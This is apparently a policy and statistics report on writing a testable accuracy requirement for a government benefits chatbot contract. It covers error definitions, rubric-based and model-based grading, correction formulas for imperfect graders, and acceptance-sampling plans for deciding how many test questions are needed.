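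Their objection concerns political pressure, but the same vagueness also causes problems for an agency that only wants correct answers. An undefined duty can let an official penalize a vendor she dislikes or let a vendor excuse poor work. Defining factual error by reference to the benefits manual would leave less room for both, because the income limit for a family of three does not depend on who is in office.

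### How other templates make performance measurable

Governments and professional bodies elsewhere have written model terms that an agency can copy. Four of these terms make a vendor's performance measurable in different ways.

A group of public buyers and legal experts, with support from the European Commission, wrote the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI and updated them in 2025. The fuller version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one is for other systems. The fuller version comes closest to what the benefits agency needs because the parties describe the required levels of accuracy, and the metrics for measuring them, in an annex. They still have to choose the numbers, because an annex that reads "high accuracy" would add nothing to GSA's clause.

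Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that distinguish between a firm using AI to do its work and a firm supplying an AI system. In cases like Deloitte's, which are of the first kind, an official can check whether the consultant asked permission to use AI and kept the required records, even if she cannot judge every sentence of the report. The US rules on contractors' own use of AI are weaker. M-25-22 excludes AI that a contractor uses at its own option, and recommends only that agencies consider requiring disclosure. GSA's clause normally does not apply to a contractor's internal tools. A US agency that commissioned a report like Deloitte's could therefore receive invented citations without the vendor breaking either set of rules.

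IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE, guides the buyer through defining the problem, evaluating vendors and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring the result, and it includes scoring tools. Used well, it might have led Supply Ontario to question the small weight it gave to accuracy. But the standard does not set an acceptable failure rate for any system, and an agency can follow a sound process and still buy a poor product.

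At the local level, the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, offers a form called the AI FactSheet. Vendors use it to describe their system, the data behind it, how they tested it and how well it performed. The form suits small agencies because every bidder provides the same information. But the figures come from the vendor's own tests, which may use easier questions than the public asks.

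| Template | What an agency can check | Who supplies the accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's clause | Deadlines for notice, access for testing, deletion of data | The agency, if it adds one |
| EU model clauses, fuller version | Performance against the levels in an annex | The agency and the vendor, in the contract |
| Australian model clauses on contractors' use of AI | Permission to use AI, and records of its use | The agency, if it adds one |
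| IEEE 3119 | The steps taken and the scores given to bidders | The agency, during the purchase |
| GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet | The vendor's disclosures about testing and limits | The vendor, from its own tests |

The benefits agency could use the FactSheet to compare bidders, take the rights to test and suspend from GSA's clause, and add an annex that follows the EU model, with its own limits for all errors and for severe errors. The FactSheet figures would help the agency choose which assistants to test, but it should base the limits in the annex on its own questions.

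## How can an agency write an accuracy requirement that can be tested?

Suppose the benefits agency's first draft of its contract annex is one sentence: "The system shall be accurate." Officials cannot test the assistant against that sentence, so the two sides have to settle the missing details one by one.

### What counts as a wrong answer

The assistant's task is to answer questions from the public, in English or Spanish, about who qualifies for food assistance in the agency's state, how to apply and how to keep benefits. The clause should name the state because the rules differ between states. *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025) quotes the example that all SNAP applicants in Texas face limits on their assets, but the vast majority in California do not. An answer that is right for Texas could stop someone in California from applying.

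The agency then has to decide whether graders should judge single claims, whole replies or whole conversations. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, judged claims. They generated 22,066 questions and expected answers from GOV.UK, the UK government's website. An LLM split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the expected answer. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

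score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the expected answer has five facts and a reply makes ten claims, eight of which are supported, then precision is 0.8, recall is 1, and the score is 0.89.

This is useful for comparing models but risky as a contract term, because one of the two unsupported claims could be that students can never get food assistance. Recall also depends on the number of supported claims, regardless of which facts they cover, so a reply could omit an important exception and still get full marks. Averages can also hide bad replies. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, because a minority of its replies scored very low.

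The contract should require graders to judge each reply as a whole, so that one severe error fails the reply however many true statements surround it. Graders also need to read the preceding conversation. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a study of a coffee brand's ordering assistant, describes a customer who mentions a dairy allergy while confirming an order. Nobody can tell whether "order confirmed" is a safe reply without knowing what is in the cart. Similarly, an applicant might mention in her first message that she is a student, then learn from the third reply that her income is low enough and wrongly conclude that she qualifies.

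Errors also need classes, because a benchmark that marks every answer right or wrong ignores the size of the mistake, as *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) points out. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 1*, by a company that builds products for SNAP recipients, gives a clear case of a harmful output: telling an eligible person that she is ineligible. The benefits agency could define its classes by what might happen to someone who relied on the answer:

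| Class | What could follow from relying on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe error | The person fails to claim benefits, loses them, has to repay them, or misses a deadline or appeal | An eligible student learns that she does not qualify |
| Ordinary error | Inconvenience or confusion | The assistant gives the wrong closing time for an office |
| No error | Nothing | The wording is clumsy, or the reply omits an exception that cannot apply to the person |

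Partly correct answers cause the most arguments. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a UK body that helps people with tax, asked GOV.UK Chat, the government's new chatbot, whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back a winter heating payment. The chatbot said no, although other income could have taken the person over the £35,000 threshold, and advised checking total income further down in its reply (LITRG, *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). A vendor could call that reply correct while the agency calls it misleading. The contract can settle such disputes by counting a definite answer as an error if it depends on facts the person has not given, even when the reply mentions the condition later.

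The chatbot also told the testers that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax, when tax may be due. This is a severe error under almost any definition.

A chatbot's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how strictly the agency treats partial answers. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% in the earliest tests. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate covered only part of the question. The 10% failure rate might be much lower under the benefits agency's definition, which ignores omissions that do not matter to the person asking.

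### When the assistant does not answer

Referring someone to a caseworker is the right response to some questions and a failure on others. If the agency counted no referrals against the vendor, the assistant could refer everyone without penalty, but if it counted all of them, the vendor would have a reason to make the assistant guess.

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer. The agency should therefore calculate accuracy as a percentage of all questions asked, not just those answered, and set a separate limit on unnecessary referrals. A referral is unnecessary if the manual and the facts given are enough to answer the question.

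Models may instead decline too few questions. In the tests by Majithia and colleagues, none of the 11 models declined more than 1.6% of questions, though all sometimes answered badly. These models had no government manual or instructions to refer hard cases, so the agency's assistant may behave differently. The 50 unsettled questions suggested for testing the uncertainty duty in GSA's clause would also reveal whether it declines too rarely.

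### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A vendor may offer a public benchmark score instead of a new test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that nearly every paper had a weakness that made it less certain the benchmark measured what it claimed to. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. Its criteria were realistic public-sector tasks, linked together as they are in real work, and results for cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all of these demanding criteria. An assistant that only answers questions does not need a benchmark that meets them all, but the shortage of realistic public-sector tasks affects the benefits agency too.

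Even a benchmark on the right subject has limits. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on SNAP questions, and the top score on 12 October 2026 was 76.93%, by Claude Opus 5. The best score on an earlier version was 71.7% in June, when Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model was good enough to be trusted with SNAP guidance. These scores are a good reason to doubt a vendor who promises 99% accuracy without evidence, but they apply to general models, not to an assistant that has one state's manual and can pass hard cases to staff.

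Public answers also go out of date. Majithia and colleagues expected changes to GOV.UK to make their answers outdated almost immediately, and they plan regular updates. The answers to the benefits agency's own questions can go out of date too, but the agency knows when its rules change.

The agency should draw its test questions at random from those that people have already asked by telephone, by email and on its website, after removing personal details. Questions written by an LLM tend to be tidier than real ones, which is why Majithia and colleagues imitated the style of posts on public forums such as Reddit. A random draw will contain few rare but dangerous cases, such as those involving students who have just left foster care. Caseworkers can write extra questions to cover these cases, but the agency should report the results separately, because combining the two sets would distort the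 failure rate.

### How many errors to allow

An agency can start by comparing the harm errors cause with the price of reducing them. Suppose one in ten people who receive a severe error acts on it and loses $600 in benefits. Each severe error then costs applicants $60 on average. With 100,000 questions a month, a severe error rate of 2% costs them $120,000 a month, and a rate of 1% costs them $60,000. If the vendor would charge $20,000 a month more to get from 2% to 1%, the improvement is clearly worth buying. If getting from 1% to 0.5% would cost another $40,000 a month and save applicants $30,000, it is not worth buying on financial grounds alone.

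That calculation suggests a limit of 1%, which still allows up to 1,000 severe errors a month. The calculation leaves out hunger and stress, and the people who lose benefits are not the ones who save money on the contract. The agency should therefore treat 1% as the loosest limit it could defend, and set a lower one if vendors can meet it at a reasonable price.

An agency can also use its staff's current accuracy as a guide when it sets the requirement. OMB tells agencies that are considering performance incentives to check whether their measures can capture baseline performance. Actual accuracy may be lower than an agency's own reports suggest. The Canada Revenue Agency had reported accuracy and call quality of more than 87% since 2019. Auditors made 167 calls to its enquiry lines between February and May 2025. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency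 Contact Centres* (2025), staff accurately answered 56% of the auditors' general questions about benefits and 17% of those about individual taxes.

The auditors also listened to recordings of real calls, in which the same staff accurately answered 89% of general questions about benefits, compared with 56% of the auditors' own questions, which may have been harder. For a fair comparison, the benefits agency should give caseworkers the same questions as the assistant and have the same graders mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from a person. If caseworkers will use the assistant, the agency should also measure their accuracy with its help, as Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues did for non-profit caseworkers in *LLMs in social services* (2026).

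An assistant that is as accurate as staff is not always good enough, because if it misreads a rule, it may give the same wrong answer to everyone the rule affects, whereas caseworkers tend to make different mistakes. If staff are right only 56% of the time, the agency has reason to improve their training as well as to buy software. But rejecting an assistant that makes half as many severe errors as staff would also harm applicants if they would otherwise wait in a telephone queue for a worse answer.

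Suppose caseworkers make severe errors in 1.5% of their answers and errors of any kind in 5%, and the agency sets limits of 1% and 3% for the assistant. The agency should check during the competition whether any bidder comes close to these limits. If none does, it can narrow the task or start with an internal assistant whose answers caseworkers check.

A limit also needs a confidence level, because the error rate in a sample can be lower than the true rate by chance. If 0.8% of the sampled replies contain severe errors, the true rate could still be above 1%. The contract has to state whether this uncertainty counts against the vendor or against applicants. Under a 95% confidence rule that favours applicants, an assistant whose true rate is 1% or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing. The vendor therefore needs a true rate well below 1% to be fairly sure of passing, and it will price its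 offer accordingly.

Each retest gives a poor assistant another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 5% each time, it has a 10% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 14% chance in three. The agency should limit the number of attempts and use new questions each time.

### The finished clause

With those decisions made, "the system shall be accurate" becomes:

> 1. The Assistant shall answer questions from the public, in English or Spanish, about who qualifies for food assistance in the State, how to apply and how to keep benefits.
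> 2. Graders shall judge each reply as a whole, considering the conversation before it and the policy manual in force on the day of the test.
> 3. A reply contains an error if it makes a false statement, states a rule that has no basis in the manual, or leaves out a condition that changes the answer for the person asking. A definite answer that depends on facts the person has not given is an error, even if the reply mentions the condition later.
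> 4. An error is severe if a person who relied on the reply could fail to claim benefits, lose them, have to repay them, or miss a deadline or an appeal.
> 5. A referral to a caseworker is not an error, but it is unnecessary if the manual answers the question on the facts given.
> 6. The Agency shall draw the number of questions stated in Schedule A at random from enquiries of the previous 12 months. It shall not show them to the Contractor before the test.
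> 7. Two caseworkers shall grade each reply separately. If they disagree, a third shall decide.
> 8. The Assistant passes if the results show, with 95% confidence for each limit, that severe errors occur in fewer than 1% of replies, errors of any kind in fewer than 3%, and unnecessary referrals in fewer than 10%. Referrals count as replies.
> 9. If the Assistant fails, the Contractor may correct it and request one full retest on new questions. The Assistant shall continue to meet the limits in clause 8 throughout the contract.

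The numbers are invented, and an agency's lawyers would add definitions and remedies. A clause for a tool that summarises records would need to use a different unit and count different errors, since omitting a fact from a medical history can be as harmful as inventing one.

### Grading by people

Before the test, caseworkers should write a reference answer to each question and a short rubric listing what a reply must and must not contain. Suppose the manual allows most students to get food assistance only if they meet an exemption, such as working 20 hours a week. The rubric for "Can I get food stamps while at college?" might require the reply to mention the exemptions and ask about work, and count a flat "no" as a severe error. Graders can then accept different wordings without inventing a standard for each one.

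The rubric needs to score errors and omissions in a reply separately. Evaluators at the Canada Revenue Agency rated every call in a sample of its business-tax calls accurate and complete. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reviewed the same evaluations and rated 90% of the calls accurate but only 50% complete. One evaluator had passed a whole call after assessing a single answer, although the other answers were wrong.

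Two graders who work separately will catch some of each other's oversights, and their disagreements show where the rubric is unclear. The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading, though. Suppose each flags 10 of 200 answers as wrong, but they have only five of those in common. They agree on 190 answers, or 95%, although they disagree on most of the answers that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

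kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. Two people who each flagged 5% of answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time. These graders agreed 95% of the time, so their kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

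Reference answers seem to help graders agree. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people graded answers about statutes using an official answer and the relevant legal documents, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people checked proposed software designs against lists of criteria and reached 0.75. The benefits agency could have its graders try the rubric on 100 practice answers and revise it until they reach a similar level of agreement. If caseworkers cannot agree on a reference answer because the policy is unclear, the agency should move that question to the set that tests whether the assistant admits uncertainty. It must do this before seeing the assistant's reply, because otherwise officials could remove questions the assistant failed.

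### Grading by models

Expert grading is slow. If two caseworkers each need five minutes per reply, grading 1,000 replies will take them about 167 hours in total. Many developers use an LLM as the grader instead, and recent models often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval*, an LLM agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, and the two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%. In *InsightPro* (2026), which compared scores for research ideas, GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between one expert and another. The correlation for a smaller model was 0.43, so an agency should not assume that a cheap grader will do as well.

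Model graders can also be better than untrained people. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two models agreed with experts more closely than crowd workers did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. But both the models and the crowd workers tended to disagree with the experts on fluency.

Overall agreement with experts is the wrong measure of a grader when errors are rare. If 1% of replies contain a severe error, a grader that passes every reply agrees with the experts 99% of the time but catches none of the errors. The agency needs separate figures for sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and specificity, the share of good answers that it passes. In *Beyond Case Law*, a model grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. The paper's results imply that the grader caught about 97% of the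 wrong answers. They also imply that it failed 15% of the good ones, often because they were correct but not specific enough, which would give a vendor good reason to complain.

An automated check on a coffee brand's ordering assistant passed all 100 conversations in a set where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a later set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or with confirming orders. It scored 113 of them as matters of voice because its rubric covered only the customer's intent, personalisation and the brand's voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use those scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. This was one company's system, and a better rubric might have prevented much of the failure. An agency can reduce this risk by giving the grader the same error classes as the contract, then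 planting known errors to make sure that they change the result.

Researchers have also found that model graders can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers generated by the same model. Majithia and colleagues warn that one of their scores may be too high because the same model produced and graded the answers, although they note that other research disputes how general this bias is. The benefits agency can avoid this possible bias by choosing a grader from a different developer than the assistant's.

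### Correcting a model grader's count

If the agency knows how often the grader is wrong, it can correct the count. The grader flags some answers that are wrong and some that are good, so:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

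Suppose a grader flags 6% of the assistant's answers as wrong. It catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct answers, so its specificity is 97%. The true failure rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.77, which is about 3.9%. In a sample of 1,000 answers, about 39 are wrong and the grader catches 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 961 correct answers, so nearly half of its 60 flags are false alarms.

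The result depends heavily on the 3%:

| Good answers wrongly flagged | Estimated true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 3% | 3.9% |
| 4% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 1.3% |

A one-percentage-point error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate by about 1.3 points, more than the 1% limit for severe errors. The agency can learn the false-alarm rate only by having experts grade a sample of the same answers, and such samples are often small. For example, in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. It wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 9%.

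Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Written for a failure rate *t*, a flagged rate *f*, a sensitivity *s* and a specificity *c*, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *t*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*w* + (1 − *t*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*g* ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of answers that the model graded, and *w* and *g* are the numbers of wrong and good answers that experts used to check it. If the model grades 10,000 answers and experts check it using 50 wrong answers and 500 good ones, the estimate of 3.9% has a margin of about two percentage points either way. About 84% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so grading another 100,000 answers with the model would barely reduce the margin.

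The same check is even less useful for the 1% limit. An assistant with a severe-error rate of exactly 1% would get an estimate of 1% on average, but the margin would again be about two points, so the agency could not tell it apart from an excellent assistant or from one with three times the allowed rate. If experts graded about 4,500 answers to check the model, the margin would still be about 0.8 points. If the agency used only the experts' grades of those answers, the margin would be about 0.3 points. When errors are this rare, correcting a mediocre grader can take more expert work than not using the grader at all.

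The correction also assumes that the grader is equally reliable on every set of answers. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these rates often change. Fiedler measured a grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, where 0 means no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using one model's correction for the other could even make the less accurate model look better. If two bidders' assistants use different models, the agency therefore needs a separate expert check for each.

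Another method, PPI++, starts with the failure rate that experts found in a sample. It then adjusts that rate by the difference between the model grader's results for the whole set and its results for the sample. PPI++ performed better than the older formula in Fiedler's simulations, but it also needs expert grades for each assistant. If a grader flags nothing, as happened with the ordering assistant, the older formula cannot recover the number of errors the grader missed.

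The benefits agency should therefore use caseworkers' grades to decide whether the assistant passes. A model grader can still search thousands of other replies for possible severe errors, which caseworkers then confirm or dismiss. The vendor can use those findings to fix the assistant, but they are not enough by themselves to establish how often severe errors occur.

### Will vendors train for the test?

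A precise measure gives vendors a reason to improve the measured number instead of the service. A review for the European Commission listed gaming and misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* notes that models do much worse on benchmarks whose developers keep the questions out of the training data.

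Most of this depends on the vendor knowing the questions. Federal agencies already have to keep their test data from vendors, and the benefits agency can go further by using each question only once. It can also send the questions through the public website, mixed with ordinary traffic once the assistant is live, so the vendor cannot easily give them special treatment. If the questions are new and resemble those applicants ask, the vendor's best way to raise its score is to answer applicants better. The UK team behind GOV.UK Chat had a similar reason to avoid fixes for individual questions. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that such fixes cannot work across hundreds of thousands of pages, so every improvement has to apply widely.

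Even with secrecy, a vendor can neglect whatever the clause leaves out. An assistant could meet all three limits with replies that are correct but too long or too technical for many applicants. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval part 3* recommends checking whether an answer is useful and specific enough to act on, because a vague answer can avoid being incorrect. The GOV.UK team tracked six qualities, including completeness and relevance, and aimed for each change to improve at least one without worsening the others. The benefits agency could track reading level and length in the same way, without making them grounds for failure. It could also ask a few applicants each month what they would do after reading a reply.

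A vague clause would leave the incentive in place, because the vendor could choose its own measure, as New York's technology office did when it calculated its chatbot's accuracy.

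## How many test questions does it take to show that failures are rare?

The clause is complete except for the number of questions the agency will ask in the acceptance test. Testing the limit on severe errors takes the most questions because these errors are the rarest.

### A test that allows no failures

In the simplest plan, the agency asks *n* questions and passes the assistant only if no reply contains a severe error. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, each reply has a 1 − *p* chance of being free of them. If the agency draws the questions independently, the chance that all *n* replies are free of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The clause requires 95% confidence, so an assistant exactly at the limit may have at most a 5% chance of passing:

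(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the agency needs 299 questions. Stricter limits require many more questions. The last column assumes, as before, that two caseworkers each spend five minutes on every reply.

| Limit on severe errors | Questions needed, with no severe error | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
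| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

The number of questions needed is about 3/*p*, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, if *n* questions produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, if a vendor's assistant answers 60 questions perfectly, the vendor has shown with 95% confidence only that the assistant's failure rate is below about 5%.

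95% confidence means that a bad assistant would pass the test at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that an assistant that passes is good enough. Suppose vendors offer 100 assistants, of which 90 make severe errors in 1% of replies and ten in 0.1%. Four or five of the bad assistants and about seven of the good ones would pass the 299-question test, so more than a third of those that passed would be bad. The agency should therefore look for other evidence of quality before the test, such as results from a trial.

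### What that test costs a good vendor

Suppose a vendor's assistant makes severe errors in 0.5% of replies, half the limit. Its chance of passing the 299-question test is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a severe-error rate of about 0.017%, or one in 5,800 replies. The agency would in effect be demanding a rate almost 60 times lower than its own contract requires. Some vendors would charge more for that, some would not bid, and others would bid and rely on chance to pass.

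The agency's risk is the chance that a system that is too poor passes the test, and the vendor's risk is the chance that a system that is good enough fails it. The 299-question test holds the agency's risk at 5%, but for this assistant the vendor's risk is 78%. With so few questions, reducing one risk increases the other, but asking more questions can reduce both.

### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers and armies dealt with this problem long before software existed by using acceptance sampling. They inspected a random sample from each batch and used the number of defects to decide whether to accept the batch. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards body NIST, explains that Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method and that the US military first used it to test bullets in the Second World War. Shipping untested bullets could have been disastrous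 in battle, but testing every bullet would have left none to ship because the test destroys them.

The military turned the method into a standard, MIL-STD-105, which was based on work at Bell Labs in the 1930s. According to *Military Standard 105* (Cook, 2022), civilian organisations adopted the standard, and the military cancelled it in 1995 in favour of civilian standards, some of which had descended from it.

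A sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size *n* and the largest number of failures allowed, *c*. The chance of passing is the chance of seeing *c* failures or fewer, which comes from the binomial formula:

P(pass) = Σ [*n*! / (*d*! (*n* − *d*)!)] *p*ᵈ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed from *d* = 0 to *c*

Plotting this chance against the true failure rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives an example in which inspectors examine 52 items and accept the batch if no more than three are defective. That plan accepts 93% of batches in which 3% of items are defective, 50% of batches with 7% defective, and 22% of batches with 10% defective. The middle of the curve matters to a buyer because a plan that rejects very bad batches may still accept many mediocre ones.

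To choose a plan, the agency needs two failure rates, one at which it wants a system to pass and one at which it wants a system to fail. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, criticises US military tests for often setting only one. Suppose the only threshold is a 10% failure rate, and the test allows two failures in 50 trials. A system that fails 5% of the time would pass this test only 54% of the time, or 28% of the time if the test allowed one failure.

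### A fairer plan for the assistant

The benefits agency could decide that an assistant with a severe-error rate of 0.5% should usually pass and that one with a rate of 1% should almost always fail. Allowing five severe errors in 1,050 questions would pass the better assistant 57% of the time. Allowing ten in 1,700 would pass it 76% of the time. With 3,000 questions and at most 20 severe errors, it passes 92% of the time, and an assistant at the 1% limit passes less than 5% of the time:

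| True rate of severe errors | Chance of passing: 299 questions, none allowed | Chance of passing: 3,000 questions, 20 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.75% | 11% | 35% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 1.5% | 1.1% | Under 0.1% |

The agency can allow at most 20 failures, because allowing 21 would raise its risk to 5.4%. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.75% meets the contract but would still fail the test about two times in three. A larger test would help that vendor, but the agency would have to pay for the extra grading.

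Grading 3,000 replies takes about 500 hours, which costs $25,000 at $50 an hour. By the earlier estimate, an assistant with a rate of 1% costs applicants $30,000 a month more than one with a rate of 0.5%, so the larger test is worth its price if it keeps the worse assistant out for at least one month. Graders can also stop as soon as they confirm the 21st severe error. If the assistant's true rate is 3%, they will reach that point after about 700 replies.

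The agency can use the same replies to check the clause's other two limits. Schedule A could read: "The Assistant passes if graders find no more than 20 severe errors, 74 errors of any kind and 272 unnecessary referrals in its replies to 3,000 questions." The last two counts are the highest that keep the agency's risk within 5% at the limits of 3% for all errors and 10% for unnecessary referrals. Writing the counts into the contract avoids later disputes about which statistical method to use.

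The clause also allows one retest. If the vendor changes nothing between tests, an assistant at the 1% limit has a 6.8% chance of passing at least one of the two, and the 0.5% assistant has a 99% chance. The retest therefore helps good vendors a great deal and adds little risk for the agency. To keep its risk below 5% over both tests, the agency needs to allow fewer severe errors in each.

### Related questions count for less

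The calculation assumes that each reply gives independent evidence. Truett similarly writes that in military tests the method applies to a task repeated under the same conditions, with every trial drawn from the same population. For the assistant, this means testing one version throughout and drawing each question separately.

Suppose the agency instead draws 600 conversations and grades five replies from each. If the assistant misunderstands an applicant's household in its first reply, it may repeat the mistake in the other four. Those five errors tell the agency less than errors in five unrelated conversations would. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

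effective sample = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of replies in each group, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. It is 0 if an error in one reply does not change the chance of an error in the others, and 1 if the replies in a group always succeed or fail together. With 3,000 replies in groups of five and a correlation of 0.25, the effective sample is 3,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.25), or 1,500. If the agency still allows 20 severe errors, its risk of passing an assistant at the 1% limit rises from 3.5% to about 11%. The 0.5% assistant's chance of passing falls from 92% to about 85%.

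The agency can avoid this by drawing 3,000 conversations and grading one randomly chosen reply from each. It would then have to give more weight to replies from long conversations, because each of those replies had a smaller chance of being chosen. If the agency instead draws individual questions at random from a list of all questions, it doesn't need to weight them. Many of the questions drawn may be about students, but this does no harm because the sample reflects how often people ask about students.

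Rewording creates the same problem. A vendor could take 30 questions, write 100 versions of each and advertise a 3,000-question test. If the correlation between results on versions of the same question were 0.5, the effective sample would be about 59 questions. Rewordings are still useful for measuring consistency, but they cannot replace new questions.

A statistical framework that NIST published in February 2026 makes a closely related distinction. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy as how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating each question can make both estimates more precise, but only adding questions can reduce the uncertainty about whether the chosen ones are typical. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in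 generalised accuracy. The benefits agency needs to know generalised accuracy, because applicants will ask different questions from the 3,000 in the test.

NIST also tried generalised linear mixed models on results from 22 LLMs and three benchmarks. This technique estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each model is, then separates variation between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. The LLMs averaged about 83% on both a task about reading tables and a task about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, their answers to any one table question were more consistent, but their scores varied more between questions. An agency that found large differences between questions in its own test would look for particular topics to repair.

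The technique often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It may also have too little data when a test contains only 20 severe errors. The agency can use the technique to find weak topics and use the simple count to decide whether the assistant passes.

### Testing dangerous topics more heavily

Suppose 5% of the agency's questions concern high-risk topics, such as student eligibility and appeal deadlines. A random sample of 3,000 questions would include only about 150 high-risk ones. The agency could instead use stratified sampling, drawing 1,500 questions at random from the high-risk topics and 1,500 at random from the rest.

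Imagine that graders find these severe errors:

| Group | Share of real questions | Questions tested | Severe errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk topics | 5% | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |
| All other topics | 95% | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% |

The raw rate is 93 out of 3,000, or 3.1%, which would be unfair to the vendor because half the test consisted of hard questions. To estimate the rate applicants would experience, the agency weights each group by its share of real questions:

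0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.49%

The limit of 20 severe errors no longer applies, because it assumed an ordinary random sample. The agency has to calculate an upper confidence limit for the weighted rate instead, and Schedule A should state how. A standard approximation gives about 0.7%. That approximation is unreliable because one group had only three errors, but even combining the separate upper limits for the two groups gives less than 0.9%, so the assistant meets the 1% limit.

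The assistant still gives seriously wrong answers to 6% of the high-risk questions. The stratified sample measures that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, whereas 150 questions would leave a margin of nearly four points. If the agency set a separate limit for high-risk topics, say 3%, it could reject the assistant even though its overall rate is acceptable.

Reweighting works only if the agency draws questions at random within each group and knows how common the group is. The agency can't reweight the extra questions that caseworkers write, because nobody knows how many real questions each one represents. It can instead require the assistant to answer all of these extra questions correctly.

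### Forecasting failures too rare to see

All these methods treat a reply as either right or wrong. But a question that the assistant answers correctly today may have a 2% chance of producing a severe error the next time someone asks it. Testers can estimate that chance by asking the same question many times, which gives some warning of failures that have not yet happened.

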